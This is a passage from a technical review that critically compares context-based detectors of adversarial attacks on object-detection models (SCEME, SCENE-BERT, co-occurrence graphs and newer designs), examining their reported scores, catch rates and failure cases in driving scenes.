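| Items to test in each image | Often hundreds of regions | Usually a few objects |
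| Locates the attacked object | Flags individual regions | Flags the image, and the lowest score suggests a suspect |

SCEME uses more information than SCENE-BERT, and it detected more attacks overall on VOC with Faster R-CNN. The gap was largest for hiding attacks, where SCENE-BERT has no information about the missing object. But the extra information can also hurt detection. Yin and colleagues show two images in which an attack changed an object's label, from bird to boat in one and from horse to dining table in the other. SCENE-BERT caught both attacks, but SCEME missed them. They suspect that SCEME's auto-encoders relied on visual features at the expense of context. This is plausible because an attack changes the visual features to match the false label.

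The main practical advantage of SCENE-BERT is that it works with different detectors. Yin and colleagues used it with both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, a family of detectors that find and label objects in a single pass, without retraining either detector. SCEME can't be paired with YOLO because it needs the regions from the first stage of Faster R-CNN. Even replacing Faster R-CNN's feature-extraction network would require retraining SCEME and its auto-encoders. SCENE-BERT would still need a new vocabulary and retraining to work with a detector that has different classes.

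Yin and colleagues also describe SCENE-BERT as faster, because it tests only the reported objects while SCEME goes through hundreds of regions. The argument is reasonable, but running time also depends on how much computation each item needs. SCENE-BERT makes a separate prediction with a six-layer language model for every object, whereas SCEME passes messages once and then runs a small auto-encoder on each region. Both would need to be timed on a given device to determine which is faster there.

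Neither model reliably identifies the attacked object. SCEME scores each region separately, so an operator can see which one raised the alarm. But an attacked object is also part of its neighbours' context. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a misclassified horse caused a false alarm on the person beside it, though they report that this was rare. SCENE-BERT can also point to the wrong object, because the word with the lowest score may describe a correctly detected object that no longer fits because of the false one. An operator can still understand a word such as "boat, cell 8" and look at that part of the image.

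### Later models of context

Researchers have continued to develop learned context models outside security. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, describes networks that use relations such as "above" and "next to" to improve detection. The three models below use context to find objects or labels that do not belong. Their papers include no tests against attackers, so they provide useful designs for a context check but little evidence of how many attacks it would catch.

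*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that identifies an object twice, once from its appearance alone and once using the surrounding objects as well. If the object belongs in the scene, the two predictions should agree. Suppose an elephant stands in a living room. From appearance alone, a classifier gives 90% to elephant and 10% to sofa, but with context it gives 30% and 70%. The method measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In this invented example, the divergence is about 0.79. For a person in the same room, whose probability rises from 90% to 95% with context, it would be about 0.02.

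Acharya and colleagues make the prediction with context using two graph networks, which they train in alternation. One passes visual features between objects. The other passes their labels, positions and sizes, so it can respond to an object that is far too large as well as to one in the wrong place. Size is harder to judge because a photograph does not directly show whether an object is large or just close to the camera. For example, the model missed an oversized laptop in a room where a laptop of normal size would have fitted.

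Acharya and colleagues tested the model on 106,036 COCO images in which they had either pasted an object from the wrong kind of setting or enlarged an object to two to five times its size. The ROC-AUC was 0.980 with the true boxes and labels, but fell to 0.771 with those from a detector.

There are also reasons to doubt that the score of 0.980 measures context alone. As a baseline, Acharya and colleagues ranked objects by the classifier's confidence, assuming it would be lower for misplaced objects, and got a ROC-AUC of 0.043. They conclude that confidence is unreliable, but a score so far below 0.5 means that the pasted objects nearly always received higher confidence than the others. Reversing the ranking would give 0.957 without using any context. The pasted objects may have been unusually easy to recognise, perhaps because nothing stood in front of them. The rules for choosing them were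 also rough, and counted cats and dogs indoors as out of context.

To be used against attacks, this design would also have to compare its two predictions with the label that the detector reported. It currently compares them only with each other, and its appearance classifier is separate from the detector. If a perturbation fools only the detector, both predictions may correctly be "stop sign", and the model will not detect a conflict.

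Position matters more in *Enhancing Egocentric Object Detection in Static Environments using Graph-based Spatial Anomaly Detection* (Lall and Liu, 2025), which uses a simulated ship's bridge where the equipment never moves. Like SCENE-BERT, the network receives only the detector's output, but it uses exact positions and sizes. It connects each object to its nearest neighbours and predicts whether the object's label is valid and, if not, what it should be. Lall and Liu trained it on frames in which they had randomly replaced some labels, whereas SCEME and SCENE-BERT learn only from normal scenes.

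When one label in a frame was wrong, the network correctly classified about 98% of labels as valid or invalid. Most labels in such a frame are valid, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. If one of 20 labels is wrong, calling every label valid is already 95% accurate. A more informative result is that the corrections raised the accuracy of two current detectors, YOLOv7 and RT-DETR, by up to 4%.

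More context did not always help. With up to five wrong labels in a frame, the network proposed the right label 96.9% of the time using seven neighbours per object, but 84.7% using all of them. It averages the neighbours' features, so including distant objects dilutes the useful information. SCEME also connects every region to every other region, but its attention scores can reduce the influence of irrelevant ones. A ship's bridge is a favourable setting for any method based on layout, and random wrong labels are easier to detect than labels an attacker has chosen to fit the scene.

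A third approach addresses the shortage of data on rare combinations. *BUSSARD* (Schween, Kruse and Rosenhahn, 2026) first uses an existing model to describe the image as a list of relations, such as "cup on table" or "plate on chair". Yin and colleagues considered such descriptions in 2021 but decided that models could not yet predict relations accurately enough, even on clean images. BUSSARD then converts each of the three words in a relation into a vector that represents its meaning. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the model, unlike a table of counts, can apply some of what it learns about cups on tables to mugs on tables.

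BUSSARD then compresses the three vectors with an auto-encoder and uses a normalising flow to estimate how probable the result is. A normalising flow is a reversible network that maps normal examples onto a bell-shaped distribution whose probabilities are easy to calculate. Less probable relations get higher scores. SCEME uses its auto-encoder's reconstruction error to flag implausible detections, whereas BUSSARD uses its auto-encoder only to compress the input.

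Schween and colleagues compared BUSSARD with an earlier method that counts relations. BUSSARD raised the ROC-AUC from 0.905 to 0.979 for dining rooms and from 0.825 to 0.953 for offices. When they replaced common words with synonyms, BUSSARD's results changed by about 2% and the counting method's by up to 17.5%. But they had only 60 normal images of each type of room, and when they trained BUSSARD on another collection of indoor photographs, its ROC-AUC for offices fell to 0.60, not far above chance. The model that extracts relations also tended to miss the abnormal ones. Schween and colleagues added the missing relations to the test data themselves, but in practice those relations would never reach the check.

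They also tried leaving out the relation, so that "plate on chair" became "plate, chair". For dining rooms, the score fell only from 0.979 to 0.952. The score therefore depended mostly on which objects were paired, which is the same information that a co-occurrence graph records.

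## How many attacks do these checks catch?

In the most direct test, SCEME caught between 56% and 89% of the attacks that fooled Faster R-CNN, depending on the type of attack and the dataset. The threshold used also flagged one clean image in ten. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports these figures for ordinary attacks aimed only at the detector. Most other results for context checks are ROC-AUC scores, which are harder to convert into a number of attacks caught.

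The results for SCEME, SCENE-BERT and Co-occurGraph date from 2020 and 2021. They all come from the Riverside group and cover only Faster R-CNN and YOLO. The attackers did not account for the check, which favoured the defence.

### The experiments and their scores

Li and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN by changing pixels in small steps, each of which moved the detector closer to the wrong output. They confined the changes to the box around one object, then measured how well each check separated regions on attacked objects from regions on clean ones. One of their baselines was Feature Squeezing, a defence that makes no explicit use of context. It reduces the number of colours in an image and smooths neighbouring pixels, then raises an alarm if this changes the model's prediction.

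*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* uses the same attack method but spreads the changes over the whole image, altering each pixel value by at most 10 steps. It uses 10,000 attacks of each type on each dataset, except for hiding attacks on VOC, which had too few suitable objects. The attacks succeeded in 78% to 96% of attempts. The paper leaves out images with a single object and scores whole images instead of regions.

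The table gives the ROC-AUC for digital attacks, written as VOC/COCO. The results for methods that score regions come from Li and colleagues, and those for methods that score images come from the SCENE-BERT paper.

| Check | Detector | Unit scored | Area perturbed | Misclassification | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurGraph | Faster R-CNN | Region | One box | 0.675 / 0.605 | – | – |
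| Feature Squeezing | Faster R-CNN | Region | One box | 0.724 / 0.681 | 0.620 / 0.682 | 0.597 / 0.578 |
| SCEME, region features only | Faster R-CNN | Region | One box | 0.866 / 0.901 | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.828 / 0.810 |
| SCEME, full | Faster R-CNN | Region | One box | 0.938 / 0.959 | 0.981 / 0.984 | 0.869 / 0.886 |
| SCEME, full | Faster R-CNN | Image | Whole image | 0.93 / – | 0.95 / – | 0.87 / – |
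| SCENE-BERT | Faster R-CNN | Image | Whole image | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| Feature Squeezing | Faster R-CNN | Image | Whole image | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.60 |
| SCENE-BERT | YOLO | Image | Whole image | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Feature Squeezing | YOLO | Image | Whole image | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.75 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.67 |

Scores for individual regions are not comparable with scores for whole images. The group scored a whole image with SCEME by taking the highest reconstruction error of any region in it, so a single badly fitting region can expose an attack or make a clean image look attacked. The two sets of experiments also used different images and perturbed different areas. SCEME's VOC scores happen to be similar in both, but SCENE-BERT's 0.88 for misclassification should be compared with SCEME's 0.93, not its 0.938.

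On that basis, SCENE-BERT matched SCEME on appearing attacks but scored 0.05 lower on misclassification and 0.21 lower on hiding. The introduction to the SCENE-BERT paper describes the method as "only 5% worse" than SCEME, which is fair for misclassification but not for hiding. SCENE-BERT's scores barely changed between Faster R-CNN and YOLO, which supports the claim that it works with different detectors, at least when they have the same classes.

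### How much of the result comes from context

Plain co-occurrence did worst against digital misclassification attacks. Co-occurGraph scored an attacked region as more suspicious than a clean one in 67.5% of comparisons on VOC and 60.5% on COCO; guessing would give 50%. Feature Squeezing, which doesn't compare objects, did slightly better.

SCEME's lead came mostly from the features that Faster R-CNN had already computed for each region. Auto-encoders trained on those features alone scored 0.866 on VOC and 0.901 on COCO, achieving about 85% of the full system's improvement over chance. Adding the gates, SCEME's explicit record of context, raised the scores to 0.938 and 0.959.

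Explicit context still removed more than half of the remaining errors, cutting the share of wrong comparisons from 13.4% to 6.2% on VOC and from 9.9% to 4.1% on COCO. The region features also carry some context, which these experiments cannot separate from appearance.

The table breaks down SCEME's scores against digital attacks by the number of objects in the image. The scores give another reason to doubt that SCEME relied mostly on the other objects to detect attacks.

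| Objects in the image | Misclassification, VOC | Misclassification, COCO | Appearing, VOC | Appearing, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.927 | 0.976 | 0.829 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.964 | 0.838 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 0.813 | 0.882 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| 6 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.909 |

SCEME scored 0.927 on VOC images with a single object, where no other object could supply context. (The overall VOC score of 0.938 can exceed every entry in its column because it also includes comparisons between images with different numbers of objects.) If neighbouring objects were the main source of evidence, single-object images should be the hardest, but for misclassification they were the easiest in both collections. The background was still available in these images, so the result does not show that SCEME made no use of context.

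Li and colleagues interpret the same numbers more favourably. They suggest that performance falls at first because objects in crowded images are smaller and receive fewer proposed regions, then rises as relations between objects begin to dominate. The results for appearing attacks fit this account fairly well. The misclassification scores recover after four objects but never reach the score for images with one object. Some groups may also be small, since Li and colleagues reported a score for any group with at least 50 attacked samples.

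Agreement between overlapping boxes seems to matter more. SCEME's score for digital misclassification on VOC rose from 0.830 when Faster R-CNN proposed one to three regions on the attacked object to 0.950 when it proposed nine to twelve. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to same-object context, since more boxes on an object create more chances for conflict. Feature Squeezing showed no such increase, which supports their explanation. However, large, clear objects probably get more regions and also give SCEME better features, which could explain some of the increase.

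Appearing attacks showed a similar pattern. On VOC, SCEME scored 0.748 when the false object did not overlap a real one, and 0.924 when the overlap was 40% to 50%. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. So a false car on an empty road is harder to detect than one on top of a bus. Much of what SCEME gains from context may come from conflicting labels for the same part of the image, which are a different kind of evidence from an unlikely pair of separate objects, such as a boat beside a stop sign.

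### How well does counting pairs work?

Co-occurGraph's low scores may understate how well co-occurrence can detect attacks. The method needs at least two objects in an image, but most VOC images contain only one class, and Li and colleagues do not state whether they excluded single-object images when they tested it. On COCO, they tested only false labels from the 11 classes for which they had trained auto-encoders. Several of these, such as person, car and chair, appear in so many kinds of scenes that a false one would seldom look out of place.

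Co-occurGraph's scores also varied erratically between types of attack. Li and colleagues used stickers as physical attacks, against which Co-occurGraph scored 0.810 on VOC and 0.546 on COCO, compared with 0.675 and 0.605 against digital perturbations. On VOC it beat Feature Squeezing, which scored 0.779 against stickers. Co-occurGraph receives only class probabilities, so whether a sticker or faint noise produced a false label should make little difference. The gap of 0.135 on VOC suggests that the result depended heavily on which objects the attacks changed, which labels they produced and how confident the detector was in those labels.

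Cai and colleagues provide some evidence about the simpler graph test, using 500 images from each collection. One of their comparison attacks chose false labels at random. When the attacker had full access to Faster R-CNN, 30% to 37% of these attempts on VOC produced the chosen label and passed the graph test. On COCO, 40% to 60% did, depending on how strong a perturbation the researchers allowed.

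These are fooling rates, so an attempt could fail because the detector resisted it or because the graph flagged it. If every attempt had fooled the detector, the graph would have flagged 63% to 70% of them on VOC and 40% to 60% on COCO. Any attempts that the detector resisted would lower those percentages, so plain co-occurrence missed at least three in ten of the attacks that fooled the detector on VOC and at least four in ten on COCO, even though the attacker made no effort to evade the check.

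COCO has more classes, which could make random labels easier to catch, but its much larger training set also creates more edges, which can let more random labels pass. Cai and colleagues also ran the attacks on detectors to which the attacker had no access, and between 12% and 35% succeeded. The lower figures are probably due to perturbations that did not transfer between detectors, so we can learn little about the graph from them.

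Random labels can also fit the scene by accident when the check is a learned model. In one attack that SCENE-BERT missed, the detector labelled a person as a horse, so the labels showed a person and a horse, which is an ordinary combination. In another, it labelled a keyboard as a second laptop. A better model of context would not necessarily catch either attack, because both sets of labels describe plausible scenes.

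### Why hidden objects are hard to detect from labels

SCENE-BERT scored 0.55 against hiding attacks on COCO, barely better than guessing. Most COCO images contain several objects, so when an attack hides one, the remaining labels usually still fit together.

The VOC score of 0.74 is better, but part of it may come from how the group selected the images. They excluded images with a single object, so every clean image had at least two. When an attack hides one of two objects, SCENE-BERT has to predict the one remaining word without any context. Its confidence would often be low, so the image would look suspicious simply because it contained a single detection. In ordinary use, many clean scenes also contain only one object, so this advantage would disappear.

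SCEME scored 0.984 against hiding attacks on COCO because it also tests the regions that Faster R-CNN usually still proposes on the hidden object. Region features alone scored 0.976, so explicit context added only 0.008. SCEME detected hidden objects mainly by the unusual features of their regions, so its success is weak evidence that relations between objects can reveal a missing object.

This score is for regions. There is no matching score for whole COCO images because the group did not run SCEME on COCO for the SCENE-BERT paper. Feature Squeezing, which also works from the pixels, beat SCENE-BERT on COCO hiding attacks with both detectors, scoring 0.74 with Faster R-CNN and 0.60 with YOLO. An operator worried about hidden objects therefore needs a check that examines the image itself.

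### From ROC-AUC to attacks caught

In Li and colleagues' study of 1,000 attacked stop signs, the catch rate changed with the threshold. The table gives each method's recall, the share of signs it flagged.

| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| SCEME, region features only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME, full | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

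Explicit context helped most when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raised the number of signs caught from 330 to 540, but at 10% it added only 20. At least for stop signs, the ROC-AUC scores therefore understate how much explicit context helps an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

The recall figures are also somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues measure false positives per region but count an attack as detected if any region on the object raises an alarm, so an attacked sign with five proposed regions has five chances to be caught. The study covers only one kind of object, and the false labels came from the same short list of classes as in the other COCO experiments.

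Feature Squeezing did worse here than random guessing, which would catch 10% of the signs at a false positive rate of 10%. This may be partly because of how Li and colleagues adapted it. They trained a separate classifier on cropped objects and applied Feature Squeezing to that, but the attacker had designed the perturbations for Faster R-CNN. If a perturbation does not fool the separate classifier, squeezing may not change its prediction, in which case the method raises no alarm.

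In the SCENE-BERT paper, the group applied Feature Squeezing to the detectors themselves. It then scored 0.53 for misclassification on VOC with Faster R-CNN and 0.77 with YOLO. These uneven results make it a poor basis for comparison. Li and colleagues claim that SCEME improves on a leading defence that doesn't use context by more than 20%, but that improvement may be due as much to a weak baseline as to SCEME.

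*ADC* measures catch rates by image, which avoids the problem of counting false alarms by region. It set the threshold so that SCEME flagged 10% of clean images, and counted an attack as caught if any region in the image exceeded the threshold. The attacks perturbed the whole image, and the tests again covered only 11 object classes on COCO.

| Type of attack | Caught on VOC | Caught on COCO |
|---|---|---|
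| Misclassification | 80% | 88% |
| Hiding | 70% | 89% |
| Appearing | 56% | 81% |

These percentages cover only the attacks that fooled the detector, which were between 78% and 99% of attempts. An attacker who knew nothing of the check had a fair chance of success. On VOC, about 39% of all attempted appearing attacks both fooled Faster R-CNN and escaped SCEME. For misclassification attacks on COCO, the figure was about 11%.

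A check can have a high ROC-AUC and still miss many attacks. For hiding attacks on VOC, the SCENE-BERT paper reports an image-level ROC-AUC of 0.95 for SCEME, but in *ADC* SCEME missed 30% of these attacks while flagging a tenth of clean images. A check that catches 70% of attacks at that false-positive rate could have a ROC-AUC as high as 0.97 if it caught the rest at slightly looser thresholds. The two experiments may also have used different images, so the figures may not describe the same ROC curve.

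### Stickers and newer detectors

Li and colleagues' results look even stronger for physical attacks than for digital ones. SCEME scored between 0.968 and 0.989 across all three types of attack and both collections. However, they added the stickers to existing images digitally rather than printing them and photographing the altered objects. They used colours that a printer could reproduce and smooth patterns that stayed on the object's surface. They also introduce the stop sign study as a test of physical perturbations.

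They argue that this favours the attacker, who can control exactly how the sticker appears in the image. That control does make the attack more likely to fool the detector, but the check may not perform as well on real photographs, where glare, distance and viewing angle would change the features of the sticker and its surroundings. Visible stickers may also be easier to detect than faint noise. For misclassification on VOC, the score from region features alone was 0.947 with stickers and 0.866 with digital perturbations.

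Nobody appears to have published a replication of SCEME or SCENE-BERT on newer detectors. The nearest recent result is in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026), which tests a different kind of check on driving images. The check flags an image when an object detector disagrees with a second model that outlines each object. The paper tests 30 pairs of models, some of which use transformers, a newer type of network, to extract features. Every pair had a ROC-AUC above 0.85 when the attacker targeted one of the two models.

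Their experiments also show that newer designs still need protection. An attack on a Faster R-CNN detector that uses a transformer reduced its mean average precision from 31.8 to 1.5. SCENE-BERT might detect such attacks about as well as it did in 2021, since it receives only labels and positions and gave similar results with two very different detectors. There is less reason to expect this of SCEME, because most of its performance came from the internal features of one Faster R-CNN model.

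## When do the assumptions behind the check fail?

A context check can fail even when nobody tries to evade it. It may flag a real but unusual scene, or miss an attack whose false labels happen to look ordinary. Both errors arise from assumptions that most of the designs share. For each assumption, the table gives an invented road scene that violates it.

| Assumption | A scene that breaks it | Likely result |
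|---|---|---|
| The training images represent the place of use | Boats on trailers often pass a junction near a harbour | Repeated false alarms |
| The class list covers what matters in the scene | A stop sign appears on a billboard, which has no class | No alarm, although the sign does not apply to traffic |
| The scene holds several recognisable objects | A lone pedestrian crosses an empty road | Nothing to compare |
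| The other detections are correct | One object changes how the detector labels its neighbours | An alarm about the wrong object, or none |
| An attack produces labels that do not fit | An attack turns a bus into a car | No alarm |
| An unusual scene is an attacked scene | A horse stands on a motorway | A false alarm about a real danger |

### Places and objects missing from the training data

A camera at a junction beside a slipway might film boats on trailers passing a stop sign every weekend. If the training photographs show boats only on water, the co-occurrence graph has no edge between boat and stop sign, and the check flags each of these scenes. Recounting pairs on images from that camera would stop the false alarms. But it would also create the missing edge, so an attacker could then add a false boat at the junction without triggering an alarm.

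A person who sees a boat on a road also sees the trailer carrying it. COCO has no class for trailers, so a check that receives only labels can't take the trailer into account. Choi and colleagues found that physical support, meaning which object rests on which, helped both to recognise objects and to find those out of context. A model of support that included trailers could learn that a boat on a trailer is plausible on a road.

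A missing class can also prevent an alarm. Suppose a truck is carrying a stop sign, or a billboard shows a photograph of one. The detector is right to report a stop sign, and a check on pairs of labels would almost certainly pass the scene because stop signs, trucks and cars are all ordinary street objects. But a vehicle that obeyed the sign would brake for no reason. SCEME might do better because it uses the area around the sign, but Li and colleagues did not test such cases.

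A longer class list would solve only part of the problem. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of misplaced objects using only COCO's 80 classes, partly because expectations about context are less well defined for uncommon objects. Data on rare pairs is also scarce. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) argue that it is unreasonable, in practice and in theory, to require every pair of classes to appear together in the training set. They were writing about detectors, but their objection applies more strongly to a graph used to flag every missing pair.

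### Real objects in unusual places

According to Li and colleagues, SCEME assumes that, without an attack, "all context profiles of a given category must be similar to each other." Collections of out-of-context images show what happens when this assumption fails.

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a simulated household to break one rule of context at a time. Their 15,773 test images cover 36 kinds of object. In some images an object floats 25 centimetres above its support, and in others it is two to four times its normal size. In 1,453 images it is somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom, and in 910 it is both floating and in an unlikely place. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed the name of a marked object, and they did worse when the context was wrong. They recognised small objects that were both floating and misplaced less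 often than small objects whose surroundings were replaced with plain grey or random noise.

Bomatter and colleagues also used an earlier collection of 2,259 images of objects cut out and pasted into photographs. The table compares objects pasted into suitable and unsuitable scenes, so both columns include the unnatural edges that pasting creates. Object size is in degrees of the viewer's field of view.

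| Object size | People, suitable scene | People, unsuitable scene | Faster R-CNN, suitable scene | Faster R-CNN, unsuitable scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1° | 18.8% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| 1.75–2.25° | 48.6% | 22.3% | 27.3% | 20.1% |
| 3.5–4.5° | 66.0% | 38.8% | 53.2% | 39.0% |
| 7–9° | 70.7% | 59.0% | 64.3% | 55.0% |

Faster R-CNN received the correct box and only had to classify the object. In ordinary use it would also have to locate the object, so it would probably do worse.

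Objects that are likely to trigger a context check are also hard for the detector to recognise. When Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a living room, a strong version of Faster R-CNN failed to detect it in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. A context check based on the detector's labels would not flag the chair, because chairs are common in living rooms.

Pasted images may exaggerate the difficulty. Bomatter and colleagues also tested their own recognition model on UnRel, a collection of more than 1,000 web photographs of unusual combinations, such as a dog riding a bike. The model was only slightly less accurate on these than on ordinary photographs. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another that includes the context, and gives the first more weight when that prediction is confident. This weighting helps with real objects in odd places, but it would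 be risky in a defence because an attack can make a model confident in a false label.

Yang and colleagues built a much larger collection of 97,722 images by using an image generator to replace one object in each COCO photograph with an object from a randomly chosen COCO class. Three vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, then assessed whether the new object's location, size and surrounding objects made sense. The models gave different answers for nearly a quarter of the images, so whether an object fits its scene is often a matter of opinion. All three gave the same answer for the other 73,929 images. They classified the object as out of context in 64,879 of these and as fitting the scene in the remaining 12%, even though its class was chosen at random.

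The collection probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. Yang and colleagues made up to three attempts to paint each new object into an image, and kept the image only if a YOLO detector recognised the object. They would have discarded any image in which the odd surroundings prevented the detector from recognising it.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small vision-language models, one each to check location, size and co-occurrence, and tested them on 2,000 unaltered COCO images. They treated every object in these images as in context. The co-occurrence model wrongly flagged 13% of them, up from 11% before it was trained on the new collection. The location model wrongly flagged about 9% and the size model 17%. If an object had to pass all three checks, the false positive rate would be between 17% and 38%, depending on how often the models made mistakes on the same images.

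When Yang and colleagues used context to help locate edited parts of an image, they left out co-occurrence to avoid false positives. In their example, an image contains only an apple and an inserted traffic light, and either object could be the one that doesn't belong.

Even a check that never flagged an ordinary scene could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a real but unusual scene, and one in 100,000 has been attacked. If the check flags every unusual scene and 80% of the attacks, it will raise 125 false alarms for each attack it catches.

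Some of those unusual objects matter more than anything else in the scene. A horse on a motorway is dangerous partly because drivers are travelling fast and don't expect it. A false detection of a horse among the same cars would produce the same labels as a real one, so a check that uses only labels can't distinguish them. If the vehicle ignored any object the check flagged, it could miss a real horse that the detector had correctly identified. A deer would be harder still, because COCO has no deer class and a detector trained on it might report a horse, a cow or nothing.

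### Are errors that fit the scene less harmful?

In *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*, Yin and colleagues concede that SCENE-BERT can't detect an attack that turns a bus into a car. They add that a context check is meant to complement other defences, and that attacks which fit the scene are "likely to be less disruptive". They argue that an autonomous vehicle that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it, whereas turning a speed limit sign in the middle of a road into a stop sign could be disastrous.

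The reply works for the bus because the vehicle would avoid a bus and a car in much the same way. But the harm from an error depends on what the system does with the label, which has little to do with how well the label fits the scene. The invented examples below include several dangerous errors whose labels fit the scene and a harmless one whose label does not.

| Attack | Do the labels still fit? | Possible consequence |
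|---|---|---|
| A bus becomes a car | Yes | Little, if the vehicle avoids both |
| A parked car becomes a sofa | No | Little, if the vehicle avoids both |
| A pedestrian disappears | Usually | The vehicle does not brake |
| A false pedestrian appears on a crossing | Yes | The vehicle brakes suddenly in traffic |
| A speed limit of 30 becomes 80 | Yes | The vehicle drives too fast |

The missing pedestrian is the clearest counterexample, because SCENE-BERT did little better than guessing at detecting attacks that hid objects in COCO images. The problem also occurs outside driving. If an attack made a surveillance system label the knife in someone's hand as a phone, the false label might fit the scene better than the true one.

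Yin and colleagues' check might miss even the false stop sign that they use as an example of a disruptive attack. A person could see that there is no junction, but SCENE-BERT would receive only a stop sign among cars, trucks and people, which is a common combination.

Yin and colleagues' claim that context checks can complement other defences still holds despite these examples. But the examples contradict, at least for driving, their claim that the attacks these checks miss tend to be less harmful. Yin and colleagues illustrate that claim with the bus but do not measure the harm caused by the attacks that SCENE-BERT missed.

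### How much can context add?

Context has often improved ordinary detection less than researchers hoped. Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017), in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, reviewed results from 12 papers. On PASCAL images, most methods improved most classes by less than two points of average precision, a measure out of 100 that rises when true detections rank above false ones. They then estimated the largest improvement possible if a system made the best use of context.

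Barnea and Ben-Shahar divided the detections of each class into ten bands of confidence, then split each band according to whether some relation held, such as "the image has another suitcase". Suppose a band contains 100 reported suitcases, 50 from images with another suitcase and 50 from images without another. If 40 of the first 50 are real but only 10 of the second 50 are, the first group should rank higher. They ranked all the groups by their ratio of true to false detections and recalculated the average precision. They used the correct answers both to determine the context and to choose the best relation for each class, so a real system should gain less.

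For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the limit was 5.5 points for suitcases and 4.7 for hot dogs, two of the classes with the most to gain, but only 1.6 for cats and 1.5 for zebras. For a different detector on KITTI, a collection of road scenes, it was 0.7 points for cars, 1.8 for pedestrians and 1.6 for cyclists. These are the classes that matter most to an autonomous vehicle, although the low limits may partly reflect the short class list, which leaves few relations to use.

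They also tested how well context could separate confident true detections from an equal number of confident false ones, which is closer to what a context check does. When the false detections on KITTI were really other kinds of object, the best relation correctly classified 75% of detections for cars, 67% for pedestrians and 58% for cyclists, compared with 50% for guessing.

Co-occurrence did badly in a related test by Yang and colleagues, who removed an object from an image and asked which of 80 classes it belonged to. Ranking the classes by how often they appear with the other objects gave the right answer 1.5% of the time, compared with 1.25% for guessing. A model that used the image was right 16.3% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the co-occurrence method, which had to guess whenever there were no other objects. But it suggests that the background and the position of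 the missing object contain much more information than a list of neighbouring labels.

These results concern the ordinary mistakes of detectors, so they do not limit how many attacks a context check can catch. Barnea and Ben-Shahar cite a finding by Wolf and Bileschi that context added little to a reasonably good detector because few of its confident false detections were out of context. An attacker who picks labels at random produces this rare kind of error, a confident detection that is out of context. Context may therefore be more useful against careless attacks than in ordinary detection, but this advantage disappears if the attacker picks a label that fits the scene.

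### When the detector itself relies on context

A context check uses each object's neighbours as evidence about that object. But the detector computes all the labels from the same image, and each label can depend on pixels far from the object. Rosenfeld and colleagues show a partly hidden cat that a YOLO detector labelled "zebra". The label changed to "cat" when they erased everything except the cat, and to "dog" when they then filled the area outside the box with random noise.

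In one study, researchers moved a pasted object across 29 images and compared the detector's other boxes with those from the original image. They counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections. The match with the original detections fell below 50% at 4.5% of these positions. The figure was 22.4% under a criterion so strict that almost any shift in a box counted. A real but unexpected object can therefore disturb the detections that a context check would use to judge it, though large changes were uncommon when the object didn't cover those detections.

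An attacker can make the effect much stronger. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) placed a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top left corner of VOC images, where it did not touch any object of the class under attack. They adjusted the patch's pixels to lower the detector's score for one class, such as "person", wherever that class appeared. This reduced YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.0% to 55.4%. A white patch, a patch of random noise and a patch showing an ordinary out-of-place object had almost no effect, so the loss came from the adjusted pixels.

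One patch could also work on many images. Saha and colleagues trained a patch for each class on one set of images and tested it on others, with a similar loss of accuracy. On the KITTI road scenes, the patches reduced the average precision for people from 51.7% to 34.2%, and for cars from 59.0% to 31.8%. The researchers suggest that an attacker could print a patch and stick it on a wall or a bumper, but in these experiments they added the patches digitally.

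A label-based context check offers little protection against this attack because the attack hides objects from the detector. SCEME might respond to the strange patch, but the patch might also change the region features SCEME uses. Saha and colleagues did not test either kind of check.

They tried to make YOLOv2 depend less on context. One version used smaller filters in its later layers, so each detection drew on a smaller part of the image. For another, they pasted out-of-context objects into the training images. Their preferred method calculated how much each part of the image influenced a detection, then trained the detector to keep that influence inside the object's box. They trained a separate patch against each version, and the table gives the mean average precision.

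| Version of YOLOv2 | Clean images | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Smaller filters | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Trained with out-of-context objects | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Trained to keep influence inside the box | 76.1% | 64.8% |

With smaller filters, the patch had no effect, but the detector was 17 points less accurate on clean images. The preferred method lost less than one point on clean images and prevented about two-fifths of the damage. Saha and colleagues call context a "double-edged sword" because an attacker can hide an object using the same distant pixels that help a detector recognise it.

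Limiting the detector's own use of context could make a separate context check more useful. The labels of neighbouring objects would depend less on the suspect object, so they would be better evidence about it. The detector would also be less likely to miss a real object in an unusual place.

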